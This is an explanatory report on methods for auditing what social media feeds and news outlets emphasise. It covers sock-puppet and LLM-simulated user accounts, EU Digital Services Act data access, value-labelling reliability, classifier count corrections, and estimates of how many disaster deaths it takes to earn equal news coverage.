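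A Democrat who sees a video attacking her party might swipe away after two seconds, and the system would learn to show her fewer. The TikTok accounts kept watching, which the system could have treated as interest. The 14.2% figure for anti-Democratic videos may therefore describe the feed of a Democrat who never skips an attack. A real user would also watch cooking videos, send clips to friends and stop when she got bored, all of which would change what the system showed her next. The system learned its predictions from people, so its predictions for an account that behaves like none of them are guesses.

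This objection weakens the percentages more than the comparison between the two groups. Republican accounts followed the same script and saw far fewer attacks on their own side, so the script alone can't explain the gap. But real Republicans and Democrats use TikTok differently. Giving both groups identical habits removes that influence, which helps isolate the platform's response but makes the result a poorer guide to what the two parties' voters see. *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality* likewise cautions that results from sock puppets may not hold for real users.

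### Language models as simulated users

A newer approach uses a language model to select the account's actions, as Morosini and colleagues did with GPT-4o in their audit of X. Each account first followed some of the users X suggested. It then browsed eight times a day for about ten minutes, half of the time in each feed. For every post, the model selected whether to like it, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it.

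Each persona controlled 80 accounts with identical instructions while the researchers varied the profile that X could see, so a difference between feeds would reflect X's response to the profile. Human volunteers can't provide this comparison, because the same person can't browse as both a 25-year-old and a 55-year-old.

Unlike a fixed script, these accounts react to content, but their behaviour was still unusual. The instructions pushed them to act on at least one post in five, so that X would have enough to learn from. The time they spent on each post also depended on how quickly the model answered. X's ranking predicts whether a user will linger on a post, so it may have learned from pauses unrelated to interest.

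Researchers still have a poor understanding of how closely such agents match people. They have found that a language model given a demographic description can reproduce the spread of opinions in surveys fairly well, but choosing what to like in a feed is a different task. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) cites evidence that agents vary less than people, that statistical relationships in their answers can differ from those in human data, and that repeated runs can give different results. If agents with the same persona are too similar, an audit will understate how much feeds vary among people of that type.

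Many studies have not properly tested whether simulated users behave like real ones. According to *Towards Simulating Social Media Users with LLMs* (2026), researchers often ask human raters whether simulated behaviour looks plausible, or compare overall statistics, but neither method shows that a model can reproduce what a particular person does. *Do LLM-Driven Agents Exhibit Engagement Mechanisms?* (2026) adds that an agent may produce humanlike behaviour through a different process. Such an agent could respond differently from people when the feed changes, which is when an auditor relies on it.

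Morosini and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how well GPT-4o imitates X users, but they argue that comparisons between accounts with the same persona only require its behaviour to be consistent, and realistic enough for X to personalise the feed. If the model likes angry posts a little too often, it does so in both groups, and the constant error cancels out. This argument doesn't fully cover the headline amplification figures, because a tendency to like angry posts could lead X to fill the For You feed with them. The measured amplification of toxic posts would then partly reflect GPT-4o's bias.

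Both kinds of puppet generally break platforms' rules against automated accounts. Sandvig, who had warned about American anti-hacking law in a 2014 paper, later joined other researchers in suing the US government over it. In 2020 a federal court concluded in *Sandvig v. Barr* that merely violating a website's terms of service is not a crime under that law. Morosini and colleagues cite the case and also consulted a law clinic. Platforms can still delete accounts or bring civil claims. Fake likes and follows also raise an ethical problem, because they feed into a system that serves real people. The X accounts never posted anything, which limited their effect on others.

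### Asking the platform

Some companies let approved researchers search public posts through an interface. This can help establish the inventory, but the interface doesn't record which posts a given person was shown, so it can't replace the methods above.

It also does not return every public post. Bekavac and Mayer ran one account on Instagram during the 2024 US campaign and one on TikTok during the German campaign, saved over 4,000 recommended posts, and looked for the same posts in the companies' research tools. They found about 75% of the TikTok posts and 50% of the Instagram posts. For those posts, the tools left out most of the accompanying data, including labels that seem to show whether the platform had fact-checked a post or limited its spread.

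The Instagram figure is now outdated because it largely reflects an earlier rule that gave researchers full access only to accounts with at least 25,000 followers. Meta lowered the threshold to 1,000 in November 2024 and to 100 a year later. By Bekavac and Mayer's count, the current rule would exclude only 2.5% of the posts in their feed. A study's inventory can therefore depend heavily on a rule that the platform sets and can change.

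Instagram stories are also mostly missing, because they usually vanish before they can reach the research tool. Meta limits researchers to 1,000 queries a week. TikTok's research data excludes posts by users under 18, and new videos can take up to 48 hours to appear in it. Researchers must also delete their copies of posts that are no longer available, which makes it hard for others to check old results. *TikTok's Research API* (2025) reports that TikTok's data had faults, which the company appeared to fix in September 2024, and that they probably affected many studies, including research on that year's European elections.

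Working with the company gives researchers much better data. No outside team could have randomly assigned millions of people to different timelines, as Twitter did. But such studies are rare, and the company decides which questions researchers may ask and can end the arrangement. Outsiders usually can't repeat the analysis, because they don't have the logs.

### What the EU's Digital Services Act requires

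The European Union has tried to make access less dependent on companies' goodwill through its 2022 Digital Services Act. The law's strictest duties apply to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Four of its articles matter most to auditors.

Article 27 requires platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommender systems in their terms and conditions, including which criteria matter most, why, and how users can change the parameters. A platform can comply by explaining that it ranks posts by predicted interest. It doesn't have to say how this ranking affects the balance between tradition and caring in the feed, and it may not know what the effect is.

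Article 34 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess, at least once a year, whether their services create "systemic risks", including harm to fundamental rights, public debate, elections, public health and children. The assessment must consider the recommender system. Each company does its own assessment, and Article 37 also requires it to pay for a yearly independent audit. The auditing firm has access to internal data that academics lack, but its job is to check whether the platform has met its obligations under the Act, not to measure what the feed favours.

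Article 40 obliges the largest platforms to give qualifying researchers access to data that is already public, and the companies' research interfaces are mostly a response to this requirement. It also lets researchers request internal data, which could include records of what users were shown. They apply to a national regulator, which vets them and can then require the platform to provide the data. The detailed rules for requesting internal data took effect on 29 October 2025.

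Both routes are for research on systemic risks in the EU. Bekavac and Mayer describe some platforms rejecting applications because the project did not deal exclusively with such risks. Some also asked to see draft papers before publication. A researcher who wants to know whether a feed puts rules ahead of care would probably have to present the question as one about a listed risk, such as risks to public debate.

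The European Commission has begun to enforce the access rules. In October 2025 it issued preliminary findings that TikTok and Meta had breached them through burdensome procedures and tools that left researchers with incomplete or unreliable data. The companies can respond before any final decision. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for giving researchers too little access to public data. The United States has no equivalent law, and its constitutional protection of free speech gives platforms much more freedom over what they show.

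Article 38 of the Act may also help auditors, though less directly. It requires the largest platforms to offer a version of each recommender that does not rely on profiling the user. On TikTok, this gives European auditors a second feed to compare with the personalised one.

### News archives

Auditing a newspaper or a broadcaster is easier in one respect, because everyone can get the same edition, but finding what it published years ago is difficult. Media Cloud, a searchable collection of online news from many outlets, lets a researcher count the stories that mention a subject. Media Cloud's *Does the News Reflect What we die from?* (2025) describes how the research group Our World in Data used the collection to compare news coverage with causes of death in the United States. Terrorism's share of coverage was nearly 4,000 times its share of deaths.

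Searching is cheap and raises few privacy concerns, since the stories were public. But a count of stories gives a front-page investigation the same weight as a short agency report, and it doesn't show how many people read either. The collection also depends on software that finds new articles on each site. If an outlet redesigns its site and the software misses its stories for a month, the gap can look like an editorial decision, so a careful auditor checks the total number of stories collected from the outlet before interpreting a drop in coverage of one subject.

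The Vanderbilt Television News Archive has recorded American network evening news since August 1968. Its staff summarise each item and note when it begins and ends, so researchers can measure how many seconds a disaster received and whether it led the programme. Because a half-hour bulletin has a fixed length, giving one story more time leaves less for the others. The archive covers only a few national broadcasters, and researchers who need the pictures or the exact wording have to request the recordings, sometimes for a fee.

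CBS nearly ended the project in 1973 when it sued the university over copyright for recording its news. The case ended only after the Copyright Act of 1976 gave libraries and archives an exemption for news broadcasts.

Neither archive records how a news site arranged its homepage on a given morning or which stories it sent to readers' phones, though these decisions often determine what people notice. To study them, an auditor has to start saving the homepage at regular intervals and logging phone alerts before the event takes place.

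## Labelling posts and articles for the values they express

To calculate how much of a saved feed concerns rules or caring, an auditor first needs to know which values each post expresses. The auditor has to choose a list of values and a person or program to label the posts, and both choices affect every ratio calculated from the labels.

### Choosing a list

The main alternative to Schwartz's values is Moral Foundations Theory, which originally proposed five foundations of moral judgement. Each pairs a virtue with a vice: care and harm, fairness and cheating, loyalty and betrayal, authority and subversion, sanctity and desecration. The theory suits texts that accuse or praise people, but it has no obvious category for a post about getting rich or having fun.

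*ValuesML* (Scharfbillig, Reitis-Münstermann and colleagues, 2026) uses Schwartz's values to label a collection of news articles and party manifestos, partly because they include goals that aren't explicitly moral, such as power. Schwartz also arranges the values in a circle that predicts which ones should appear together, so researchers can test labels against it. Surveys in more than 80 countries support his theory, while the evidence that moral foundations carry over between cultures is more mixed.

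Researchers who want to change feeds often draw up narrower lists. Epstein and colleagues mention projects that focus on democratic process, well-being or keeping out low-quality information. A platform could act on the items in these lists, but the lists limit what an audit can find. For example, an auditor who labels posts only for threats to democracy can't discover that a feed displaces posts expressing tradition.

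Even with an agreed list of values, tools for detecting them in a text can disagree. Stecker and Hopp (2025), in *Moral Foundation Measurements Fail to Converge on Multilingual Party Manifestos*, scored 810 manifestos from 29 countries with six ready-made tools for detecting moral foundations. Three count words from a dictionary, two measure how close a text's meaning is to key words or questionnaire items, and one is a language model trained on labelled social media posts. The tools' scores barely correlated, except for those from one dictionary and its direct extension.

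They then used 92 of the manifestos to test whether a party's position on cultural issues predicts its moral language. For fairness, different tools produced statistically significant effects in opposite directions. An auditor who used only one of these tools would have confidently reported whichever effect it produced.

### Choosing a labeller

Dictionaries are the cheapest way to label text, but they don't account for context. The word "party" counts the same whether it refers to a political organisation or a celebration.

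Experts can take context into account when they label a text. For the ValuesML corpus, 66 researchers who had studied values marked passages in 2,648 texts in nine languages, and 21 curators resolved the researchers' disagreements. The work took almost a year and covered 74,231 sentences.

Even these experts often disagreed. When one sentence promised more qualified drivers to get children to school safely, one annotator labelled it as universal concern and another as societal security. Agreement before curation, measured with Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.486 for the 19 values. On this scale, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, and researchers often ask for at least 0.667. Scharfbillig and colleagues cite earlier work in which experts scored only about 0.1 higher than non-experts, but argue that experts' labels stay closer to the theory.

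The instructions given to the experts also influenced the results. *Values in News and Political Manifestos* (Reitis-Münstermann, Schulze Brock and colleagues, 2024), the project's guidelines, told annotators to look for the most prominent value in a passage and add a second only if they couldn't decide between the two. This improves consistency but undercounts values that are usually secondary. For example, if stories about floods are mainly about security but also show neighbours helping each other, caring will seem rarer than it is.

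The rule can also make two values seem to conflict when they don't, because a sentence that gets one label usually can't get another. In the corpus, tradition and conformity appear in the same sentence only a third as often as chance would predict, although they are neighbours on Schwartz's circle.

Project members chose articles that looked likely to express values, because earlier research had found identifiable values in only about a third of texts. The shares of values in the corpus therefore don't represent news in general.

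Crowd workers cost less than experts, but they are still too expensive to label every post in a feed study. Epstein and colleagues paid raters $15 an hour, and each rated 30 posts in about an hour, or about 50 cents per rating. With six raters per post, labelling all 265,442 posts that their browser extension collected would have cost about $800,000.

Auditors therefore use models for most of the labelling. A trained classifier learns from texts that people have already labelled, while a general language model can follow written instructions. Some projects combine models with people. For the news dataset in *Event-Centric Human Value Understanding in News-Domain Texts* (2026), Wang, Liu and colleagues had several language models propose labels and kept those on which the models strongly agreed. They checked the doubtful labels against the article, and people judged only the cases that remained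 unresolved. This saves a lot of work, but if all the models misread irony in the same way, the wrong label is kept.

### How much readers agree about a post

In *Whose Values?*, Epstein and colleagues tested how well people and models agree about the values expressed in posts from X. Participants practised on four invented posts, then had to label at least two of four test posts correctly to continue. 1,079 people each rated 30 posts, producing 32,370 sets of ratings for 5,211 posts, with a median of six raters per post. Raters began with broad groups of values, opened only the groups they saw in the post, and scored the individual values from 0 to 6.

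For each post, the researchers then ranked the 19 values by each rater's scores and correlated the rankings. A correlation of 1 means two raters put the values in the same order, and 0 means their orders are unrelated.

| One person's ratings compared with | Mean rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Unadapted GPT-4o | 0.165 |
| Another person's ratings | 0.201 |
| The average of the other raters | 0.260 |
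| GPT-4o fine-tuned on people's average ratings | 0.294 |
| A model personalised to the rater | 0.334 |

These very low figures understate agreement because most posts express few values, so most scores are zero. Suppose two people each give 1 to a single value and 0 to the other 18, but choose different values. They agree on 17 of the 19 scores, yet their rank correlation is slightly below zero. If both give every value a zero, they agree perfectly, but the correlation is undefined and the researchers had to leave the pair out. Epstein and colleagues therefore recommend using the correlations only to compare methods.

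The average error is easier to interpret. On the seven-point scale, a person's score differed from the average of the other raters by 1.11 points on average, and the fine-tuned model's score differed from the raters' average by 0.76. People disagreed most about humility and caring, with an error of 1.62 for each, and least about personal security, at 0.41. Many raters probably agreed about security by giving it a zero, since even the posts that GPT-4o had picked out as expressing it got an average score of only 0.63, so the lower error doesn't mean that readers understand security better than caring.

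A model can agree with people more than they agree with each other because a comparison of two people includes the quirks and slips in both sets of ratings. The fine-tuned model learned from average ratings of the 600 posts that raters agreed on most in a sample of 1,000, and averaging removes many of the quirks. It matched individuals about as well as the average of eight or more people did.

To personalise the labels, the researchers asked each participant 25 more questions, such as how far the post "getting the nice plates out for the holidays" reflects hedonism. They chose these questions because, in an earlier test, the answers captured much of the variation between raters. A separate statistical model for each value combined the answers with the fine-tuned model's predictions. The researchers tested these models on 1,496 new posts but not on new people. The training data included the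 same participants' ratings of other posts, so the figure of 0.334 may be too optimistic for a user who has answered only the 25 questions.

For 8 of the 19 values, people who held the value more strongly also tended to see more of it in posts: achievement, dominance, resources, stimulation, the two kinds of self-direction and the two kinds of security. In the ValuesML project, by contrast, annotators' own values had only weak and unsystematic links to their labels. Training may explain the difference, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to be sure.

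Labellers who care unusually strongly about security may see it in posts that don't express it. If they overcount it by the same proportion in the algorithmic and chronological feeds, the amplification ratio doesn't change. But if the auditor compares the share of security posts in the algorithmic feed with the share users ask for, the overcount will look like a mismatch.

### Does a value label have a correct answer?

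Epstein and colleagues argue that a post often has no single correct value label. One post in their examples warned of a strong solar storm. One participant praised it for informing others, and the researchers interpret this to mean that the participant saw care or universal concern in the post. Another wrote about the beauty of the northern lights, which suggests humility and appreciation of nature. A second post described an American football player thanking his fourth-grade teacher. One reader focused on the player's gratitude and another on his success. None of these readers made an obvious mistake. Researchers who treat such differences as information rather than error call their approach perspectivism.

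Scharfbillig and colleagues accept that much of the disagreement comes from interpretation, but they still had curators settle each case using shared rules to make labels more comparable between languages. They describe the results as approximations guided by theory, not definitive classifications.

Disagreement alone doesn't prove that every reading is equally good. In the X study, averaging more people's ratings improved agreement with individuals, which could not happen if readers had nothing in common. Some of the disagreement may come from haste, since a tired rater who skips a whole group of values gives a zero to everything in it. To separate haste from real differences in reading, researchers could ask the same people to rate the same posts again a few weeks later. If raters differ from their own earlier ratings as often as they differ from each other, the disagreement is mostly noise.

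An auditor can make useful claims without settling the dispute, as long as the claims specify a reader or a rulebook. For example, "Posts that American readers take to express obedience to rules gained space" is testable. The auditor can also recalculate the ratio with labels from different groups of readers. If it is 1.4 using Democrats' labels and 1.3 using Republicans', the finding doesn't depend on which party's reading is right. If it is 1.3 and 0.9, the auditor should report both figures.

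Some questions depend on how the user herself reads the posts. If she complains that her feed goes against her values, personalised labels fit the complaint better than consensus labels, even if experts would disagree with her reading. But without a single correct label for each post, an auditor can't say that 20% of a feed is about security regardless of who reads it.

### Expressing a value and endorsing it

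A text can express a value without supporting it. When Epstein and colleagues used GPT-4o to find posts for their raters, they told it to count a value whether the post supported or opposed it. Under that instruction, "Respect the law" and "Only cowards obey the law" could both score highly for rule conformity. If a feed boosted posts like the second one, an auditor could accurately report that it amplifies posts expressing rule conformity, but most readers would wrongly conclude that the feed favors posts in support of following rules.

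Some classifiers also record whether a post supports or opposes a value. Epstein and colleagues describe an earlier study of Reddit that found a strongly negative stance towards conformity in forums such as r/AbolishTheMonarchy. A count that didn't separate support from opposition could have listed that forum among those that emphasise conformity.

The ValuesML annotators added a second label for whether a text presents a value as attained or constrained. Most values appeared more often as attained, but security appeared more often as constrained, perhaps because political texts often describe threats. This label still doesn't measure whether the writer approves of the value. An editorial warning that budget cuts have made a town unsafe presents security as constrained because its writer cares about security.

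News reports add another difficulty, because the people in a story may hold different values from the journalist. Wang and colleagues therefore attach each value to an actor and record whether the actor's behaviour agrees with or contradicts it. If a factory dumps waste in a river and residents sue, the factory acts against the preservation of nature and the residents act for it, while the reporter may take no side.

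How much of this detail an auditor needs depends on the claim. Counting the stories that involve each value may be enough to show that a newspaper gives more attention to security than to nature. To show that the newspaper promotes security, the auditor also has to know whether the stories support or oppose security and whose view they present.

### How a threshold changes the count

A trained classifier usually gives each sentence a probability of expressing each value, and a threshold turns that probability into a yes or no. Yeste and Rosso (2026), in *Measuring Human Values in Text With Classifiers*, tested how much the threshold matters. They trained a classifier on English versions of the ValuesML texts and compared its counts with those from the expert labels for 14,569 sentences that were not in its training data.

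The classifier found 39% too few value mentions at the default threshold of 0.5 and 28% too many at the threshold that maximised its benchmark score. That score, macro-F1, falls with missed labels and false labels but doesn't count sentences correctly left unlabelled. Most sentences don't express any particular value, so a classifier can often raise its score by applying labels more readily.

Yeste and Rosso also tried setting each value's threshold so that the classifier used that label as often as the experts had in a separate sample. This brought the total number of labels within 1% of the experts' total and left the benchmark score almost unchanged. But the method relied on the new texts resembling the sample, and the totals for individual languages were still off by 16.5% on average.

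Even at its best threshold, this classifier reached a macro-F1 of only about 0.34 out of 1. Broader categories are easier to detect. In *Do Schwartz Higher-Order Values Help Sentence-Level Human Value Detection?* (2026), Yeste and Rosso report a score of 0.58 for detecting two broad groups, growth and self-protection. An auditor who uses broad groups gets more reliable labels but can't distinguish obedience to rules from tradition.

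Language models also miscounted values in these tests. When Yeste and Rosso prompted Gemma-2-9B, a small open model from 2024, with labelled examples, it found 61% to 86% too many value mentions. After they fine-tuned it, it found 54% too few. The prompted model found stimulation more often in news than in manifestos, although the experts had found it in 6.9% of manifesto sentences and 2.1% of news sentences. These error rates may not apply to the much stronger models that now exist, but an auditor still has to check a model's counts before relying on them.

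### Why differences between groups shrink

An audit usually compares two groups of texts, and a classifier can get the overall total nearly right while getting the difference wrong. Yeste and Rosso give an example in which a value appears in 14% of manifesto sentences and 6% of news sentences. The classifier finds half of the sentences that express the value, so its true positive rate is 0.50. It also wrongly labels 5% of the sentences that don't, a false positive rate of 0.05. The measured share in each group is:

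measured share = true positive rate × true share + false positive rate × (1 − true share)

For manifestos, this gives 0.50 × 14% + 0.05 × 86% = 7% + 4.3% = 11.3%. For news, it gives 0.50 × 6% + 0.05 × 94% = 3% + 4.7% = 7.7%. The average of the two shares is 9.5%, close to the true 10%, but the gap has fallen from 8 points to 3.6. Subtracting one group's equation from the other's gives the general formula for attenuation:

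measured gap = (true positive rate − false positive rate) × true gap

In the example, the gap shrinks from 8 to 0.45 × 8 = 3.6. This happens because the classifier misses more sentences in the group where the value is common and has more chances to wrongly flag sentences in the group where it is rare.

Amplification ratios shrink too. If the 14% were the value's share in an algorithmic feed and the 6% its share in the chronological one, the true ratio would be 2.3, but the auditor would measure 1.5. If a feed boosts two values equally, the one that is harder to label will appear less amplified. An auditor who ranks values by amplification may therefore partly be ranking them by how easy they are to label.

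The formula assumes that the classifier makes errors at the same rates in both groups, which is often untrue. Yeste and Rosso's classifier wrongly applied the label "universal concern" to 8.1% of the manifesto sentences that did not express it, but to only 2.8% of such news sentences. The extra false labels in the manifestos widened the measured gap and offset the shrinkage. When the researchers used thresholds matched to the experts' labels, this effect kept differences between manifestos and news at almost their full size across the 19 values, while differences between languages shrank by about 40%.

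### Correcting the counts

If the error rates are known, an auditor can recover the true share by subtracting the false positive rate from the measured share and dividing by the difference between the true and false positive rates. For the manifestos in the example, (11.3% − 5%) ÷ 0.45 gives the true share of 14%. On the real texts, this correction inflated differences by a factor of 2.6 to 3.9, depending on the version, because the error rates differed between manifestos and news. The gap for universal concern was 10.2 points according to the experts and 30.4 after correction.

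Another remedy is to measure in a labelled sample how much gaps shrink, then divide new gaps by that factor. For gaps between languages, this restored them to about 90% of their proper size on average. But it magnified random errors, and the mean error across all the language comparisons rose from 1.29 to 1.54 points. The factor also has to come from a similar comparison. When the researchers applied the factor for languages to the gap between manifestos and news, they overcorrected it by almost half.

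Averaging the classifier's probabilities instead of counting its labels doesn't help with comparisons either. After calibration, the averages gave an accurate total for the whole collection but understated the differences between languages by more than 60%.

The most accurate remedies used labelled documents from every group in the comparison. Suppose an auditor is comparing manifestos with news, and a classifier detects a value in 11% of new manifesto sentences. In a sample of expert-labelled manifestos, the classifier detects the value in 12% of sentences and the experts in 15%. The auditor adds the missing 3 points to the new estimate, making it 14%, and then makes a separate correction for news, so the classifier's errors no longer have to be equal in the two groups.

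With about 58 labelled documents per language, the best version of this method detected 86% of the language differences that were statistically significant in the expert labels. Uncorrected counts, using the thresholds matched to the experts' labels, detected 49%. With about 22 documents per language, the corrected method detected 60% of these differences, compared with 51% for the uncorrected counts. With about six, the corrected method did worse than simple counting. Each language had its own team of annotators, so the correction may partly reproduce the teams' habits. The French and English teams found a value in 30% of sentences, while the Hebrew team found one in 86%.

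For an audit of X, the groups would be the algorithmic and chronological feeds, and people would need to label posts from both. Epstein and colleagues found that raters disagreed about equally over posts from the two feeds, but a model might still mislabel one feed more than the other. If ranking favours sarcastic posts and the model labels them by their literal meaning, its errors will be concentrated in the algorithmic feed and can create a false skew. Twenty posts per feed would be too few to detect this. The documents in Yeste and Rosso's test averaged nearly thirty sentences each, so 22 of them contained over 600 labelled sentences. An auditor of short posts should plan to label several hundred from each feed.

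## Estimating exchange rates from news coverage

The best-known estimate of an exchange rate in news coverage, from Eisensee and Strömberg's *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief* (2007), uses the death tolls of natural disasters. The paper covers 5,212 disasters in 143 countries between 1968 and 2002, drawn from the EM-DAT database. EM-DAT includes an event if it kills at least ten people, affects at least 100, or leads to a state of emergency or a call for international help.

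### Regressing coverage on severity

The researchers coded each disaster as 1 if they found a story about it on the evening news of ABC, CBS, NBC or (from 1995) CNN, and 0 if they didn't. They searched the Vanderbilt archive's headlines and summaries for the country and the type of disaster, from two days before the event to 40 days after it. The networks covered about a tenth of the disasters.

They then fitted a regression, which in simplified form is:

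chance of coverage = type effect + *b* × ln(deaths) + *c* × ln(people affected) + country, year and month effects

Deaths include missing people whom the authorities presume dead. The people affected are those who were injured, lost their homes or needed immediate help. The type effect is the extra chance of coverage a disaster gets from being, for example, a volcanic eruption instead of a food shortage. The country effects account for the networks' generally greater interest in some countries than others, such as in Mexico than in Malawi, and the year and month effects account for changes in the news over time.

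Because the formula uses the natural logarithm, ln, of deaths, multiplying the deaths by a given factor adds the same amount to the chance of coverage whatever the starting number. Eisensee and Strömberg estimated *b* at 0.0605, so a tenfold increase in deaths adds about 14 percentage points, whether from 10 to 100 or from 1,000 to 10,000. They estimated *c* at 0.0123, so a tenfold increase in the number of people affected adds about 3 points. Both estimates come from the 2,926 disasters with figures for deaths and people affected.

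### From coefficients to a casualty ratio

Suppose an eruption kills *V* people and a food shortage kills *F*, and the two are otherwise alike. The type effect is 0.64 for volcanoes and 0.00 for food shortages, so the two have the same chance of coverage when:

0.64 + *b* × ln(*V*) = 0.00 + *b* × ln(*F*)

Moving the logarithms to one side gives ln(*F*/*V*) = 0.64 ÷ *b*. The casualty ratio is therefore:

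*F*/*V* = exp(difference in type effects ÷ *b*) = exp(0.64 ÷ 0.0605) ≈ 39,300

The published figure is 38,920, and the small gap comes from rounding. For every person who dies in an eruption, about 39,000 would have to die in a food shortage for the networks to be equally likely to cover the two disasters.

| Disaster type | Share covered | Type effect | Deaths that match one volcano death |
|---|---|---|---|
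| Volcano | 30% | 0.64 | 1 |
| Earthquake | 33% | 0.59 | 2 |
| Fire | 14% | 0.49 | 12 |
| Storm | 14% | 0.30 | 280 |
| Flood | 9% | 0.25 | 674 |
| Landslide | 7% | 0.23 | 882 |
| Epidemic | 2% | 0.19 | 1,696 |
| Drought | 4% | 0.17 | 2,395 |
| Cold wave | 6% | 0.15 | 3,150 |
| Food shortage | 3% | 0.00 | 38,920 |

(In their introduction, Eisensee and Strömberg attach a ratio of 40,000 to droughts, but in their results it belongs to food shortages.)

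The networks covered eruptions only ten times as often as food shortages, but the casualty ratio is 39,000, partly because death tolls had a weak effect on coverage. If a tenfold increase in deaths adds 14 points, closing the 64-point gap between the two types takes about 4.6 tenfold increases, and 10<sup>4.6</sup> is about 40,000. If the networks had responded twice as strongly to deaths, the same gap would have given a ratio of about 200. A huge casualty ratio can therefore reflect indifference to death tolls in general as much as a preference for volcanoes.

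Applying the ratio also requires extrapolating far beyond the data. The average eruption with a known toll killed 853 people. By this ratio, a food shortage would have to kill 33 million people to match its news coverage, but the deadliest disaster in the data killed 1.3 million.

To compare locations, the researchers ran a separate regression with continents in place of countries. Europe's effect was 0.25 and Africa's was 0.04. An African disaster needed 45 times as many deaths as a European one of the same type to have the same chance of coverage. The ratio to Europe was 3 for South and Central America, 43 for Asia and 91 for the Pacific. The researchers did not report this regression's coefficient on deaths, but the ratios imply it was about 0.055.

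### How uncertain the ratios are

Small errors in a type effect become large errors in the ratio, because the formula puts the difference between the two effects in an exponent. The standard error is 0.09 for volcanoes and 0.10 for food shortages. Calculating the uncertainty of the difference exactly also requires the covariance of the two estimates, which measures how much their errors move together, but Eisensee and Strömberg don't report it.

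If the covariance is zero, the standard error of the difference is √(0.09² + 0.10²), or about 0.13, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 0.38 to 0.90. The casualty ratio could then be anywhere from about 500 to 3 million. The covariance is probably positive, since the researchers estimated both effects relative to earthquakes, and that would narrow the range somewhat. But even if the type effects were exactly right, the standard error of *b* would allow ratios from about 12,000 to 190,000.

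The data strongly support the claim that the networks favoured eruptions over food shortages with similar tolls, because even a ratio of 500 is large, but they don't support treating 38,920 as a measurement. The ratio for Africa is less uncertain. Its coefficient of 0.055 and standard error of 0.04, which already refers to the difference from Europe, give a range of about 11 to 190.

These ranges cover only random error. A famine can build for months, so a report in the third month would fall outside the 40-day window. The search also required the word "famine" or the phrase "food shortage", so it would miss a story about hunger that used neither. The data included only 38 food shortages, and both problems make them look less covered than they were.

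### Comparing shares of deaths with shares of coverage

Our World in Data used a simpler method in an analysis published in October 2025. It took 15 causes that accounted for about three quarters of American deaths in 2023 and used data from Media Cloud to count the articles from the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Fox News website that mentioned each cause repeatedly. It then compared each cause's share of the coverage with its share of the deaths.

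Heart disease and cancer caused 56% of these deaths but received 7% of the coverage. In the New York Times, homicide's share of coverage was 43 times its share of deaths, and terrorism's was over 18,000 times. The pattern was similar at all three outlets, despite their different politics, and in a collection of more than 200 American sources.

Terrorists killed 16 people in the United States that year, so even a terrorism ratio of 18,000 means that only about an eighth of the counted articles concerned terrorism. The Media Cloud searches also included terrorism in foreign conflicts, so articles about Hamas's attack on Israel that October would have raised the ratio without adding to the death count, which covered only the United States. The ratio is also unstable because there were so few deaths. Another attack that killed 16 people would have halved it if coverage had stayed the same. Media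 Cloud's account of the work gives the lower figure of nearly 4,000.

Comparing two causes of death by their ratios of coverage share to death share gives a kind of exchange rate. Heart disease caused 29% of the deaths and received 2.8% of the New York Times coverage, about a tenth of its share. Homicide received 43 times its share, so the average homicide death got roughly 450 times as much coverage as the average death from heart disease. But this average doesn't show how coverage would change if the number of deaths changed. If 450 more people died of heart disease, the paper would probably not run another story. Our World in Data cites earlier research in which changes in death rates explained only a tiny part of the changes in coverage. Eisensee and Strömberg's regression does estimate how coverage varies with deaths, holding other measured factors constant.

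Estimating an exchange rate requires a measure of each crisis's severity as well as a count of articles. For example, the Media and Journalism Research Center's *Humanitarian Crisis Coverage Report* (2025) analysed 78,667 English-language articles on ten crises and found an average of 58.5 a day about Gaza and 19.4 about Ukraine. To calculate how many victims of one war received as much coverage as one victim of the other, an auditor would have to decide whether to count deaths, displaced people or people without enough food, and each choice could give a different rate.

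### Different audiences have different rates

All the estimates so far, apart from the crisis counts, concern American outlets. In *Social and Genetic Ties Drive Skewed Cross-Border Media Coverage of Disasters*, Fetzer and Garg (2025) studied 466 news sources in 123 countries, using about 135 million articles from 2016 onwards and 3,769 disasters. The study appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026, according to the University of Warwick's *Research finds that global media distorts coverage of climate disasters* (2026).

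Fetzer and Garg counted each news source's daily articles about each foreign country. For every disaster, they compared the first three days with the surrounding period, adjusting for how much the source usually covered that country and for worldwide changes in news coverage. The number of articles about a country rose on average by 7.4% after an earthquake, 2.9% after a technological accident such as a transport crash, 2.1% after a wildfire and 1.3% after a storm. They found no reliable increase after floods, droughts or extreme temperatures.

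A three-day window suits earthquakes much better than droughts, which have no clear first day. The researchers also tried a window from a week before to a week after the start, and the pattern remained. Even that window would miss a drought that became news after two months.

Coverage rose substantially once a disaster had killed more than about 20 people. If there is such a threshold, a few extra deaths affect coverage much more near 20 than far above it.

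To compare countries, Fetzer and Garg trained a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, to predict coverage of hypothetical storms. In the German media, a storm that killed 100 people in Bangladesh would get about the same relative increase in coverage as one that killed 62 in Mexico or 43 in Italy. In the Indian media, 45 deaths in Bangladesh would match 100 in either Mexico or Italy. The exchange rate is therefore about 2.3 deaths in Bangladesh to one in Italy in the German media, and about 2.2 deaths in Italy to one in Bangladesh in the Indian media.

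These rates are much closer to 1 than the American ratio of 45 between Africa and Europe, but Eisensee and Strömberg measured the chance of any coverage, while Fetzer and Garg measured the percentage increase in articles about a country. If a newspaper rarely mentions a country, a few articles can double its coverage of that country. The random forest explained only about 19% of the variation in these increases, so its rates describe averages and predict individual cases poorly.

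Deaths had more effect on coverage when the two countries had close social ties, as measured by Facebook friendships, or genetically similar populations. Trade, colonial history and shared language mattered much less. In the University of Bonn's *Droughts and Floods Attract Little Media Attention* (2026), Fetzer says genetic similarity is probably a sign of personal ties rather than the cause. Personal ties could increase empathy, but they could also help news travel faster, and the study can't separate these explanations.

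### Newsworthiness and moral worth

Eisensee and Strömberg defined newsworthiness as a story's appeal to the audience as the media perceive it, which is not a judgement of what a life is worth. A ratio of 45 therefore does not mean that American networks value a European life 45 times as much as an African one. It is easy to misread the ratio that way, and the title of Our World in Data's 2017 article about these ratios, *Not all deaths are equal*, suggests that reading.

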